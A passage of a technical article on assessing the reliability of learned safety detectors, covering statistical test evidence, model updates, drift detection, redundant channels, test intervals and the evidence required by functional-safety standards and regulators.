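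The assessor states how likely successive outcomes are to be positively correlated and how likely they are to be negatively correlated. The method then finds the prior distribution, consistent with those probabilities, that gives the lowest confidence in the safeguard. Salako and Zhao's example has a target probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, the figure for the hardwired secondary system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant.

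One of their three imaginary assessors is 63% sure before testing that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. With a 5% doubt in each direction, their theorem gives approximately these results:

| Demands without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

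After about 20,000 demands without a failure, further successes lower the worst-case confidence in the safeguard. A good safeguard, with a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁵, has a 0.7% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a bad one would almost certainly pass if all the tests were effectively the same test. A longer record without failures is therefore stronger evidence for a bad safeguard with repeated tests than for a good one with independent tests.

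Only doubt about positive correlation has this effect, as doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference. Salako and Zhao suggest that successes could cluster because the tests are too easy or because the check for failures is missing some. Failures could be missed at the press if someone replayed thousands of recordings and the scoring program had a fault. The assessor can reduce this doubt by planting known failures and checking that the program reports them, which is more useful at that point than another 80,000 clean demands.

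This approach assumes that the probability of failure on demand and the correlation stay the same throughout the test, so it cannot represent drift, such as an update to the system or a season in which failures are more common. Salako and Zhao leave those cases to future work.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

When a maker releases a new model, it may argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one and that the old one's record should count for it. Regulators sometimes accept this kind of argument. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues give two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020): American rules that allow a medical device onto the market if it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and French railway rules that require a change to be at least as safe as what it replaces.

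The argument is weak if the assessor has any real doubt that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Suppose the old version's pfd is known to be one in 1,000 and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If it is worse, it might fail every time, so its worst-case expected pfd is about 10%. Tests soon rule out anything that bad, but the doubt still limits how low the estimate can go. In one of their examples, with the same 90% confidence and an old version whose pfd averaged about one in 1,000, the worst-case expected pfd could never fall below about one in 10,000, however many tests the new version passed.

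Being certain that the new version is no worse does not remove every difficulty. It seems cautious to take the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one and then update it with new tests. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be optimistic. For an old version with an average pfd of about 10⁻³, the figures are:

| Clean demands on the new version | Expected pfd, reusing the old distribution | Worst-case expected pfd |
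|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

For example, suppose the old version's pfd was either 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶, with equal probability. Someone who reuses this distribution for the new version and then sees 10,000 demands without a failure will all but rule out 10⁻³ and expect a pfd of about 10⁻⁶. But the update may have improved a bad version from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. That version would have a 37% chance of passing the test, though it might still be too unreliable to use. Allowing for this possibility raises the expected pfd to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 27 times higher.

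The same mathematics applies when unchanged software moves to an environment that is supposedly no harder. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

An assessor can rarely justify being certain that an update to a learned system does no harm. The assessor can test this by replaying the same labelled recordings through both releases and counting, for each release, the recordings on which only that release fails. Suppose the new release misses 40 entries that the old one caught, and catches 31 that the old one missed. Two equally good releases would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the result is compatible with either release being better. The comparison needs recordings that the maker did not use to train the new release.

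Road testing raises this problem with every software update. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that a fatal failure could force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete. They say a constant rate might still be a reasonable first approximation if a separate, conventional safety system prevents most accidents, because the car's overall accident rate may then stay steady while the learned part changes. But they add that an update also changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch. At the press, a new camera release could miss fewer hands overall but start to miss the same ones that the light curtain tends to miss.

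For events common enough to show a trend, Zhao and colleagues used growth models instead. They fitted the models to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, in which the car hands control to a human driver, and corrected the forecasts using the models' past errors. They recommend this method for planning tests, but its forecasts are poor evidence of safety because a company can reduce disengagements without preventing accidents.

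### Detecting drift and the delay before an alarm

If nobody knows in advance when a failure rate will change, the owner has to watch for changes. The simplest drift detector counts failures among labelled demands, which are those whose outputs someone has checked for correctness. Suppose the workshop labels 500 entries a month and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more misses. At a miss rate of 1%, it expects five misses a month and raises a false alarm in about 3% of months. After the rise to 1.9%, it expects 9.5 misses and raises the alarm in about 48% of months.

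Cutting the labelling by half makes detection slower:

| | 500 labelled entries, alarm at 10 misses | 250 labelled entries, alarm at 6 misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, at 1% | 3% of months | 4% of months |
| Alarms after the rise to 1.9% | 48% of months | 34% of months |
| Average wait for an alarm | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Chance of no alarm in three months | 14% | 29% |

With 200 entries a day and 20 working days a month, the camera would miss about 36 more hands in each month of delay, and the light curtain would have to detect them.

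A cumulative-sum detector accumulates evidence across months. Each miss adds to a running total, each success subtracts a little, and the total never goes below zero. At the same false-alarm rate, it would need roughly 900 labelled entries to detect this change, compared with about 1,050 for the monthly count, a saving of about a week. Any detector is limited mainly by the number of failures available to count.

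That limit is severe for safeguards that rarely fail. If the camera missed one hand in 10,000 and that rate nearly doubled, the workshop would need about 50,000 labelled entries a month to do as well as it does with 500 in the example.

Watching the inputs is much faster. The workshop could count hard entries in the same 500 images without checking whether the detector was right. It would expect 25 if 5% of entries were hard and 50 if 10% were. An alarm set at 40 would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of months at the 5% rate and would detect the change in about 94% of months at the 10% rate. But this works only for features that someone thought to count, and it doesn't measure the failure rate. Fresh paint on the wall might also trigger an alarm without affecting the detector.

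Input monitoring misses the other two kinds of change in the table at the start of this section, because neither a new rule about tools nor a new release of the model alters the images. To detect an unannounced release, the owner can replay a fixed set of stored images every week and compare the outputs with last week's. The press detector always gives the same output for the same image, so any difference means something has changed. If an update alters 1% of outputs, a set of 1,000 images will almost certainly reveal it. If it alters 0.1%, the chance of detecting it is about 63%. For a language model that chooses its words at random, the owner needs to compare the outputs statistically instead.

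### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss

Some systems include a second program that estimates how much each input differs from the training data. If an image is too unfamiliar, the press stops regardless of the main detector's output. This can help with wet gloves if none appeared in the training images.

Suppose again that wet gloves make up 1% of entries, and that the detector misses half of them and 1% of everything else. Its overall miss rate is 1.49%. Now add a program that flags 90% of wet gloves and 2% of other entries. If the flags on other entries are independent of the misses, the miss rate falls to about 1.02%. Nearly all the remaining misses involve familiar entries, which the program is not designed to flag.

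It would also miss the rise in dark gloves from 5% to 10%, because each dark glove resembles those in the training images and only their share has changed. If the maker's training set wrongly labelled some gloved hands as empty presses, such hands will also look familiar, but the detector will still miss them. A program that relies on the main detector's internal features may fail on the same entries as the detector, so the assessor should measure how often both fail together.

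A camera that freezes on an image of the empty press is a particularly bad case. The main detector detects no hand, and the second program finds nothing unusual because the empty press is probably the most common scene in the training data. A conventional check that each image has a new time stamp would catch this fault if the camera stamps an image only when it takes one.

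## Deciding whether and how to reduce testing

A robot welds parts inside a fenced cell, and about twice a year someone walks in while it is moving. Two cameras watch the cell, each with a learned detector from a different maker, and either can cut the robot's power. Every month, technicians switch off the robot and carry a dummy into the cell 100 times to test the cameras. The owner wants to test less often and has a target of at most 10⁻³ undetected hazards a year, or one entry in 1,000 years that no safeguard detects.

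At two demands a year, the cameras meet this target if they both miss no more than one entry in 2,000. Each detector misses 1% of entries, with the same mix of easy and hard cases as at the press. Whether the pair meets the target depends on how often the two detectors fail together:

| Assumption about the two detectors | Joint failure probability | Undetected hazards a year |
|---|---|---|
| Their failures are independent | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
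| Both find the same entries hard | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| They always miss the same entries | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻² |

The owner can conclude that the pair meets the target only by assuming that their misses are independent. Experience in use can't confirm that assumption, because supporting the target with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without an undetected entry. About 6,000 staged entries without a joint miss would also be enough, but if the second row is right, that test would produce about ten joint misses. This evidence doesn't justify testing the cameras less often.

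### Adding a simple channel

Suppose the owner covers the floor with a pressure mat that cuts the power through its own relay and has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻². Even if the detectors always miss the same entries, the expected number of undetected hazards a year is now

2 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

If each detector's miss rate rises to 1.9%, the figure becomes 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. It reaches the target only when both detectors miss 5% of entries. The owner only has to show that the miss rates stay below 5%, which staged tests can check. The owner no longer has to know how often the detectors fail together or show that their miss rates are stable.

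*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one when the system approaches an unsafe state.

The calculation assumes that the mat fails independently of the cameras. This is plausible if the mat fails because of a broken wire, but someone standing on a stack of pallets puts no weight on the mat, and the pallets may also hide them from the cameras. If both missed a person for this reason on one entry in 1,000, that would add 2 × 10⁻³ undetected hazards a year, twice the target. To meet the target, shared causes can affect no more than about one entry in 2,500. Staged tests would reveal the pallet problem only if somebody thought to include pallets, so the owner should also look for such causes in the layout and remove them.

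### Choosing the interval

A simple formula can allow for changes that make a detector worse between tests:

average hazard rate = *h* + *r* · Δ · *T*/2

where *h* is the usual hazard rate, *r* the number of harmful changes a year, Δ the increase that each causes and *T* the test interval in years. On average, a change lasts for half an interval before a test reveals it.

Suppose that once a year an unannounced change raises both miss rates from 1% to 10%. With the mat in place, the hazard rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ a year until the owner corrects the problem. If five misses in 100 staged entries trigger an alarm, the next test will detect the change in a given camera with a probability of about 98%. Ignoring the other 2%, the average hazard rates are:

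| Interval between camera tests | Mat tested yearly | Mat tested every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three months | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Six months | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One year | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |

The right-hand column assumes that the mat's pfd doubles when its test interval doubles. The owner could test the cameras every six months, but only if they keep testing the mat every year, because the case for testing the cameras less often depends on the mat.

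Quarterly camera tests look defensible. They would meet the target at the guessed rate of one harmful change a year, and would still meet it if the rate were somewhat higher, but not if there were four such changes a year.

The formula also requires tests that can reveal the change. If the owner repaints the floor, for example, the test needs new images. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors, in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), to assume that a hidden failure persists until a test that would reveal it.

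### Ways to limit the risk

The owner can also protect against errors in these estimates:

| Choice | Uncertainty it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the credit for learned channels | How often they fail, alone or together | A better simple channel |
| Run the old and new checks in parallel | Whether the new check finds what the old one finds | Paying for both |
| Reduce testing in stages | Effects that nobody predicted | Smaller savings at first |
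| Keep a random sample at full inspection | Failures that the new check misses | Part of the old cost, indefinitely |
| Limit the conditions of use | Performance in conditions with few tests | Lost production |

A credit cap is the lowest pfd that an assessor will accept for a channel, however good its test results. ONR regards 10⁻⁴ as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, and says that several low-integrity systems together should be credited with a combined pfd no better than about 10⁻¹. It also says that whether claims for two complex computer-based systems can be multiplied "remains an open question". For stronger claims, it therefore normally expects the second system to be simple and hardware-based.

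If the owner applied the 10⁻¹ limit to the two cameras together, the mat would need a pfd of 5 × 10⁻³, which would mean testing it every six months. With no credit for the cameras, the mat would need a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which would mean testing it about every 18 days or adding a second mat. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives no credit to a car's "Comfort Channel", which handles ordinary driving. A deliberately simple safety mechanism intervenes when that channel does not respond sufficiently. With a limit, the assessor does not have to estimate a very low failure rate, but the detectors can still become worse than the limit.

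Running the old and new checks in parallel suits inspections that find many defects. If the new check finds all 59 defects that the old one found, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such defects. At 30 defects a year, that takes about two years. The robot cell has too few real entries for this method.

Parallel running also cannot show what happens when staff do the old check less often. US railroads asked the Federal Railroad Administration to let them do fewer visual track inspections if they also ran instruments that measure the track's shape. In its decision, the agency said that data from a railroad that had not reduced its visual inspections could not show that reducing them was safe (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025).

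**Staged reduction.** The railroads wanted to cut visual inspections from two a week to two a month. The Federal Railroad Administration allowed one a week and said it would consider further cuts after the first year. During that year, a railroad cannot change which lines take part, so the data stay comparable. The permission expires after five years.

Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a change that would push the hazard rate above the target. A year of quarterly tests at the cell gives 400 staged entries per camera. An alarm set at nine misses would go off falsely in about 2% of years and would almost certainly detect a rise in the miss rate to 5%. It would detect a rise to 1.9% only about 35% of the time, but at that miss rate the mat would keep the hazard rate within the target.

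A firm that reduces testing can keep testing a sample. Suppose a learned system inspects castings and passes 90,000 a year, and an inspector fully checks 2,000 of these, chosen at random. If the inspector finds no defects, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of the passed castings, or about 135 a year, are defective. Choosing the sample at random prevents staff from picking easy castings. A firm with only one robot cell can't test a sample of cells, but a firm with 200 could keep testing 20 of them monthly.

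**Limits on use.** A light sensor could stop the robot whenever the cell is too dark. If this cut hard entries from 5% to 1% of the total, each detector would miss about 0.28% of entries. Without the mat, the estimate that allows for shared hard entries would fall to 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is within the target, but the worst case would still be 5.6 × 10⁻³. A rule that staff wear bright vests would help less, because someone who wanders into the cell may not know the rule.

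Limits also depend on what engineers expect to go wrong. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how CERN's Large Hadron Collider operates within set limits and can shut down its beam when it approaches one. In 2008, an electrical fault released helium much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and CERN had to revise its protection measures.

### Rules for restoring tests

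The owner should write these rules before the reduction begins, because it is easier to explain away a bad result once the savings are in the budget. For the cell, they might be:

| Event | Immediate response | Before returning to quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|
| A camera misses a real entry | Resume monthly tests and look for the cause | Fix the cause and pass three monthly tests |
| A staged test triggers an alarm | Stop the robot until the camera passes a new test | Fix the cause and pass three monthly tests |
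| The maker issues a new release | Repeat the acceptance test before using it | Pass three monthly tests |
| The lighting, layout or work clothes change | Add the new conditions to the staged entries and test again | Pass three monthly tests |

A detector that misses 5% of entries would pass three monthly tests in a row about 8% of the time, compared with 99% for one that misses 1%.

A single real miss is a sensible trigger here because the two cameras should produce only about one every 25 years. At the press, where a camera misses about two hands a day, the workshop could never reduce testing under the same rule, so it would need to set a limit on the number of misses instead.

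*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for ONR, says that a new release may require the owner to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests, because the tests may reveal new errors.

Under the railroads' rules, a railroad must automatically return to two visual inspections a week if the instruments find more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 serious ones. It must calculate both figures by the Saturday after each instrument run, and any return to the old frequency starts the next day. The railroads had asked to return only after exceeding the limits for two months in a row, but the Federal Railroad Administration refused because this would not adequately protect against derailments. In NEI's procedure for nuclear plants, by contrast, staff first assess whether the longer interval contributed to a failure.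 An automatic rule avoids arguments about the cause but will sometimes restore tests unnecessarily.

The rules must also prevent manipulation. Whether a track fault counts as a defect depends on the speed limit, so a railroad could lower the limit before an instrument run and raise it afterwards without repairing anything, which the agency explicitly forbids. The agency can also pause the permission even when a railroad meets every condition, for example after a derailment or if the agency's inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

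Restoring tests at short notice requires trained staff, so an owner who dismisses the technicians as soon as testing falls may be unable to follow the rules.

### Who has to prove what

Opponents of reduced testing argue that nobody should remove a check that works until the replacement's failure rate is known and stable. In the railroad case, labour unions and others said that the instruments could not find every kind of defect and that experienced inspectors were particularly valuable at switches. In Congress, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* proposed requiring visual inspections at least twice a week on main lines above a certain speed class.

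The strict position is right about the two cameras without the mat, because the owner would gain from fewer tests while other people bore the risk, and the only favourable estimate depends on an unsupported assumption. But the owner doesn't need a stable failure rate once a simple channel limits the harm. A test frequency fixed by law would also prevent regulators from acting on better evidence.

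Supporters of reduced testing reply that keeping a test may also cause harm. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, guidance for the nuclear industry, reports that demands for more evidence can increase another form of risk. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, lists risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high cost and delay in the nuclear sector. ONR (2026) has proposed that its inspectors should not seek further safety improvements once a risk falls below a set level. This is reasonable if the risk estimate is sound, but for a learned system that is in dispute.

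A regulator must also give reasons when it refuses to reduce testing. *Automated track inspection goes national*, by Aii, an advocacy group that favours automated inspection, quotes a federal appeals court that called the railroad agency's reasoning for an earlier refusal "arbitrary and capricious". The court's criticism of that reasoning does not show that fewer inspections are safe.

Testing the cell less often exposes technicians to less risk but leaves more hazards undetected, and both harms can be estimated. Moving from monthly to quarterly camera tests saves eight test days and adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ undetected hazards a year. Suppose one undetected hazard in ten injures someone. If technicians have a one in 100,000 chance of injury on each test day, less testing prevents about five times as many injuries as it causes. If their chance is one in a million, it causes about twice as many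 as it prevents.

The owner therefore needs injury records from the tests themselves. The Federal Railroad Administration set a similar requirement for railroads. To show that fewer inspections reduce injuries, they must link the injuries to visual inspections, and a fall in injuries to train crews would not count.

High testing costs justify looking for a cheaper test, but they are not evidence that the detectors work. Anyone who proposes reducing testing should have to support the claimed limit on risk, and anyone who opposes the reduction should have to say what evidence would be enough.

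### Common errors and how to find them

| Error | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the learned channels' miss rates | Recalculate as if they always fail together |
| Using results from an earlier release | Compare the version in the test records with the one in use |
| Counting the same tests as prior belief and as new evidence | Ask for the date and source of each set of results |
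| Choosing the pass mark after seeing the results | Ask for the dated test plan |
| Citing a period when staff never reduced the checks | Count the checks they actually did |
| Treating days without an alarm as successes | Ask how anyone would know about a demand that every channel missed |

A group of lines can meet a limit on average even when one of them far exceeds it. Suppose a railroad groups 900 miles of track that have one defect per 100 miles with a 100-mile line that has ten defects. The group averages 1.9 defects per 100 miles and meets the limit of 2.0, even though the 100-mile line is at five times the limit. The reviewer should ask for figures for each line.

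The assumed demand rate can also include hidden credit for a learned system. ONR warns that several small claims for low-integrity systems can together greatly reduce the assumed number of demands. People might enter the robot cell only twice a year because a face-recognition camera at the factory door turns most strangers away. If that camera became less reliable and entries rose to 12 a year, the worst-case hazard rate would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻³, above the target, even if the mat and detectors were unchanged. A reviewer can find this problem by listing what keeps the demand rate low and repeating the calculation without credit for any learned system on the list.

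## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A system's owner may have sound statistics for its failure rate and still not win approval, because many safety standards require other evidence. Some standards set a maximum failure probability. Others prescribe how engineers must develop the software, or require a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

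A hypothetical product makes it easier to compare what standards and regulators accept as evidence. It is a camera with a learned flame detector that closes a fuel valve when it recognises a fire. Fires at any one site are years apart. The maker claims with 99% confidence that the detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³, because it recognised all 4,603 representative test fires. The maker plans to release a retrained model every quarter.

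### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the measure depends on how often demands arrive:

| Level | pfd, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
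| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pfd claimed for the flame detector just meets SIL 3. The same pfd would be far too high at the press, where hands enter the opening about 25 times an hour. A camera with a pfd of 10⁻³ would miss a hand once every 40 hours on average, a rate 2,500 times the highest allowed for SIL 1.

Nobody may set a target below the SIL 4 range for a single safety system. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* keeps this limit but notes that simple equipment may do better. It also notes that a single system can have several channels, so adding a second flame detector to the same system would not remove the limit.

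The standard treats random hardware failures and design faults differently. Engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures, such as a corroded relay, from failure rates and test intervals. The draft states that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of design faults, which include software faults. For these faults, it lets a company treat the target as met if the company has followed all the standard's requirements, which become stricter at higher levels.

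A SIL 3 certificate for software is therefore mainly evidence of how engineers developed it, and does not require anyone to have measured a pfd below 10⁻³. Inferring such a low pfd from a good development process is a large step, given Littlewood and Strigini's calculation that ten adequate programs out of ten justify only 92% confidence that the next will be adequate. The flame detector's maker, by contrast, has a measured result, but a detector that misses pale flames has a design fault, and the 2010 edition treats statistical testing as only one of many techniques for dealing with such faults.

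That edition is still current in October 2026. The final vote on its replacement closes on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry, IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so details from the 2025 draft could still change. The entry for the software part, IEC (2026), lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that phrase referred to programs that engineers configure with tables of data, so the new guidance may not cover machine learning.

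### Claims from past use

A company may want to use a component that has already been in service for years. IEC 61508 lets it claim that the component is "proven in use" if the component has a narrow, clearly specified function and the records cover the same configuration under sufficiently similar conditions. The statistical annex to the 2010 edition adds conditions for counting demands without a failure:

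- the demands follow the same distribution as in the intended use
- the outcomes are independent
- someone would have noticed any failure
- there were more than 100 demands and no failures

Using a count of failure-free demands as evidence requires these same assumptions in any setting. IEC has revised the annex for the third edition, with new wording and examples.

Quarterly releases make this route impractical for the flame detector, because each retrained model is a new configuration. If every site had one fire a year, the most the pfd column allows, the maker would need more than 18,000 sites to record 4,603 fires in a quarter. It would also have to find out about every fire the detector missed. Staged fires are the only realistic source of so many demands, but they count as testing, not as past use.

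### AI in safety functions

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. The report offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can existing safety standards cover it? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Partly, and additional methods can deal with the rest |
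| III | No, and nobody knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough |

One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple linear formula whose parameters engineers set by hand can be Class I throughout.

The report also grades how a system uses AI. At level A1, AI can make decisions automatically within a safety system, as the flame detector does. At A2, AI has a supporting role in the safety system, such as diagnosis. Level B covers development tools. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often demands occur. The face-recognition camera that kept strangers away from the robot cell would be at this level. Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because engineers have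 separated the two.

TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D. This rule does not exclude quarterly updates to the flame detector, because its maker retrains the model before each release. However, the report recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

The report accepts statistical evidence, but says that testing can give only a confidence bound on a model's error, not a hard upper limit, and that the bound depends on test data resembling real use. It also suggests including rare, dangerous events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This helps to find faults, but an assessor then has to weight the results by how often the events occur in use before quoting a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

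The report's advice on redundancy is less convincing. It sensibly recommends different teams, labels, training data and sensors, but it also suggests using simulation to show that the networks have no common-cause failures. A finite number of simulated fires can only put an upper bound on how often two networks fail together.

A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Another part contains worked examples, and comments on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), an October study of hydrogen leaks, still lists the specification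 as under development.

The draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 covers Class I software on its own, but covers Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It has no route for Class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can have a SIL. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, makers of Class II components will have to wait for TS 22440 or agree on an alternative with their assessor.

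### Road vehicles

Carmakers use several standards together. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronic equipment and software, while ISO 21448 also covers equipment that works as designed but not well enough. For example, a camera with a broken cable falls under ISO 26262, and one that cannot see a pedestrian against low sun falls under ISO 21448.

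At its strictest level, ISO 26262 accepts past use as evidence only after about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. This supports an incident rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with only 70% confidence. A company would need about 4.6 billion incident-free hours for 99% confidence. The service record is useful only if the component and its conditions of use stay substantially the same.

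Under ISO 21448, the carmaker chooses and justifies its own acceptance criterion, because the standard sets no universal failure rate. The carmaker then uses analysis, simulation and road tests to argue that the remaining risk meets that criterion. These methods can include importance sampling. A carmaker could therefore present a probability of failure on demand (pfd), but would have to show how it follows from the risk to people on the road.

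ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI. It calls for an assurance argument that there is no unreasonable risk, and one clause covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers first decide which parts ISO 26262 still covers, then apply the additional requirements to the AI system and its models.

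*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that weaknesses found during operation help determine the AI safety requirements. For example, if the cameras in drivers' cars kept missing people in wheelchairs, the developer should add this case to the requirements, not just retrain the model.

The document is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a planned full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

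UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a safety case and an independent assessment but does not prescribe a failure rate. The company must choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold in use, and update the case when the product changes. This suits a product with quarterly releases better than a one-time certificate does. But the company also chooses the claims and thresholds, so the value of the safety case depends heavily on how firmly the assessor questions them.

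### Aviation

Aircraft regulators limit how often an aircraft's functions may fail. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur up to once per 1,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Pai explains that engineers divide these limits among hardware parts but have not done so for software. The software guidelines omit failure probabilities by design and require a stricter development process when a failure would have worse effects.

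Pai expects learned components to need both a strict development process and a numerical limit. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance relates safety objectives to measures of a model's performance, but Pai found that it did not clarify how to derive one from the other. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI.

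The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Pai wrote in July 2025 that industry guidelines of this kind were still in preparation. Until the authorities recognise such a standard, each applicant has to agree on a method with its regulator.

The flame detector's number would not transfer directly to the sign detector in Pai's example. A malfunction of the braking system's alert has only minor effects, and the overall limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The detector is allowed only a small share of those failures, so it may miss no more than one sign in 5,000. A pfd of 10⁻³ would be five times that rate, even though it looks similar to the overall limit.

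### Nuclear plants

US nuclear policy addresses the possibility that one software fault could disable every channel of a digital protection system, which a low pfd for a single channel does not rule out. The NRC's 1993 policy required applicants to analyse such failures and, where one could disable a safety function, to provide a different means of protection. In 2023, the NRC expanded the policy so that applicants could also use risk analysis to justify other measures.

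Because there is little or no data on common-cause failures in digital systems, Azarm and Khericha (2020) say in *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, a report for the NRC, that reviewers must check diversity and defence in depth before analysts develop a probability model for them. They also found that existing guidance was not detailed enough for reviewers to treat risk models of digital systems consistently. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, risk figures likewise supplement the engineering requirements and do not replace them.

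Azarm and Khericha also report that analysts in other industries put the reliability data for SIL-certified equipment directly into their risk models. This calls for caution with software, because a SIL 3 certificate can rest on the development process, yet the risk model would treat the associated pfd as if someone had measured it. An owner who then used the model to justify less testing would be relying on a failure rate that nobody had observed.

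ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, asks for two kinds of evidence about important software. The maker has to show that it developed the software well, and people independent of the maker have to examine and test the finished product. Statistical testing can be part of this independent check, within ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system.

The tests do not make up for poor evidence about how the system was developed. If the flame detector's maker could not explain how it had chosen and checked its training data, an inspector might treat the detector as a low-integrity system. ONR's combined limit of about 10⁻¹ for such systems would then apply, no matter how many test fires the detector had recognised.

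### Medical devices and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of a device that will change after approval to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

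For example, the plan for a learned monitor that detects dangerous heart rhythms might allow quarterly retraining on recordings from more hospitals, provided that each release recognises the dangerous rhythms in all of 4,603 new test recordings. A version for a new medical purpose would fall outside the plan and need a separate submission. The FDA has no general pfd limit for such monitors. It weighs their benefits against their risks, or decides whether they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

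A plan has to allow for repeated testing. A bad release with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing. If a maker tested 40 such releases over ten years, there would be a 33% chance that at least one passed. The chance would rise if the maker trained several models each quarter and released whichever passed. Reusing the recordings would weaken the evidence further.

The plan therefore needs fresh test recordings and a record of every attempt, including failures. It also needs monitoring in use, since a release that passes in March can perform worse by June if hospitals change their equipment.

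### Fixed targets, further improvements and comparisons

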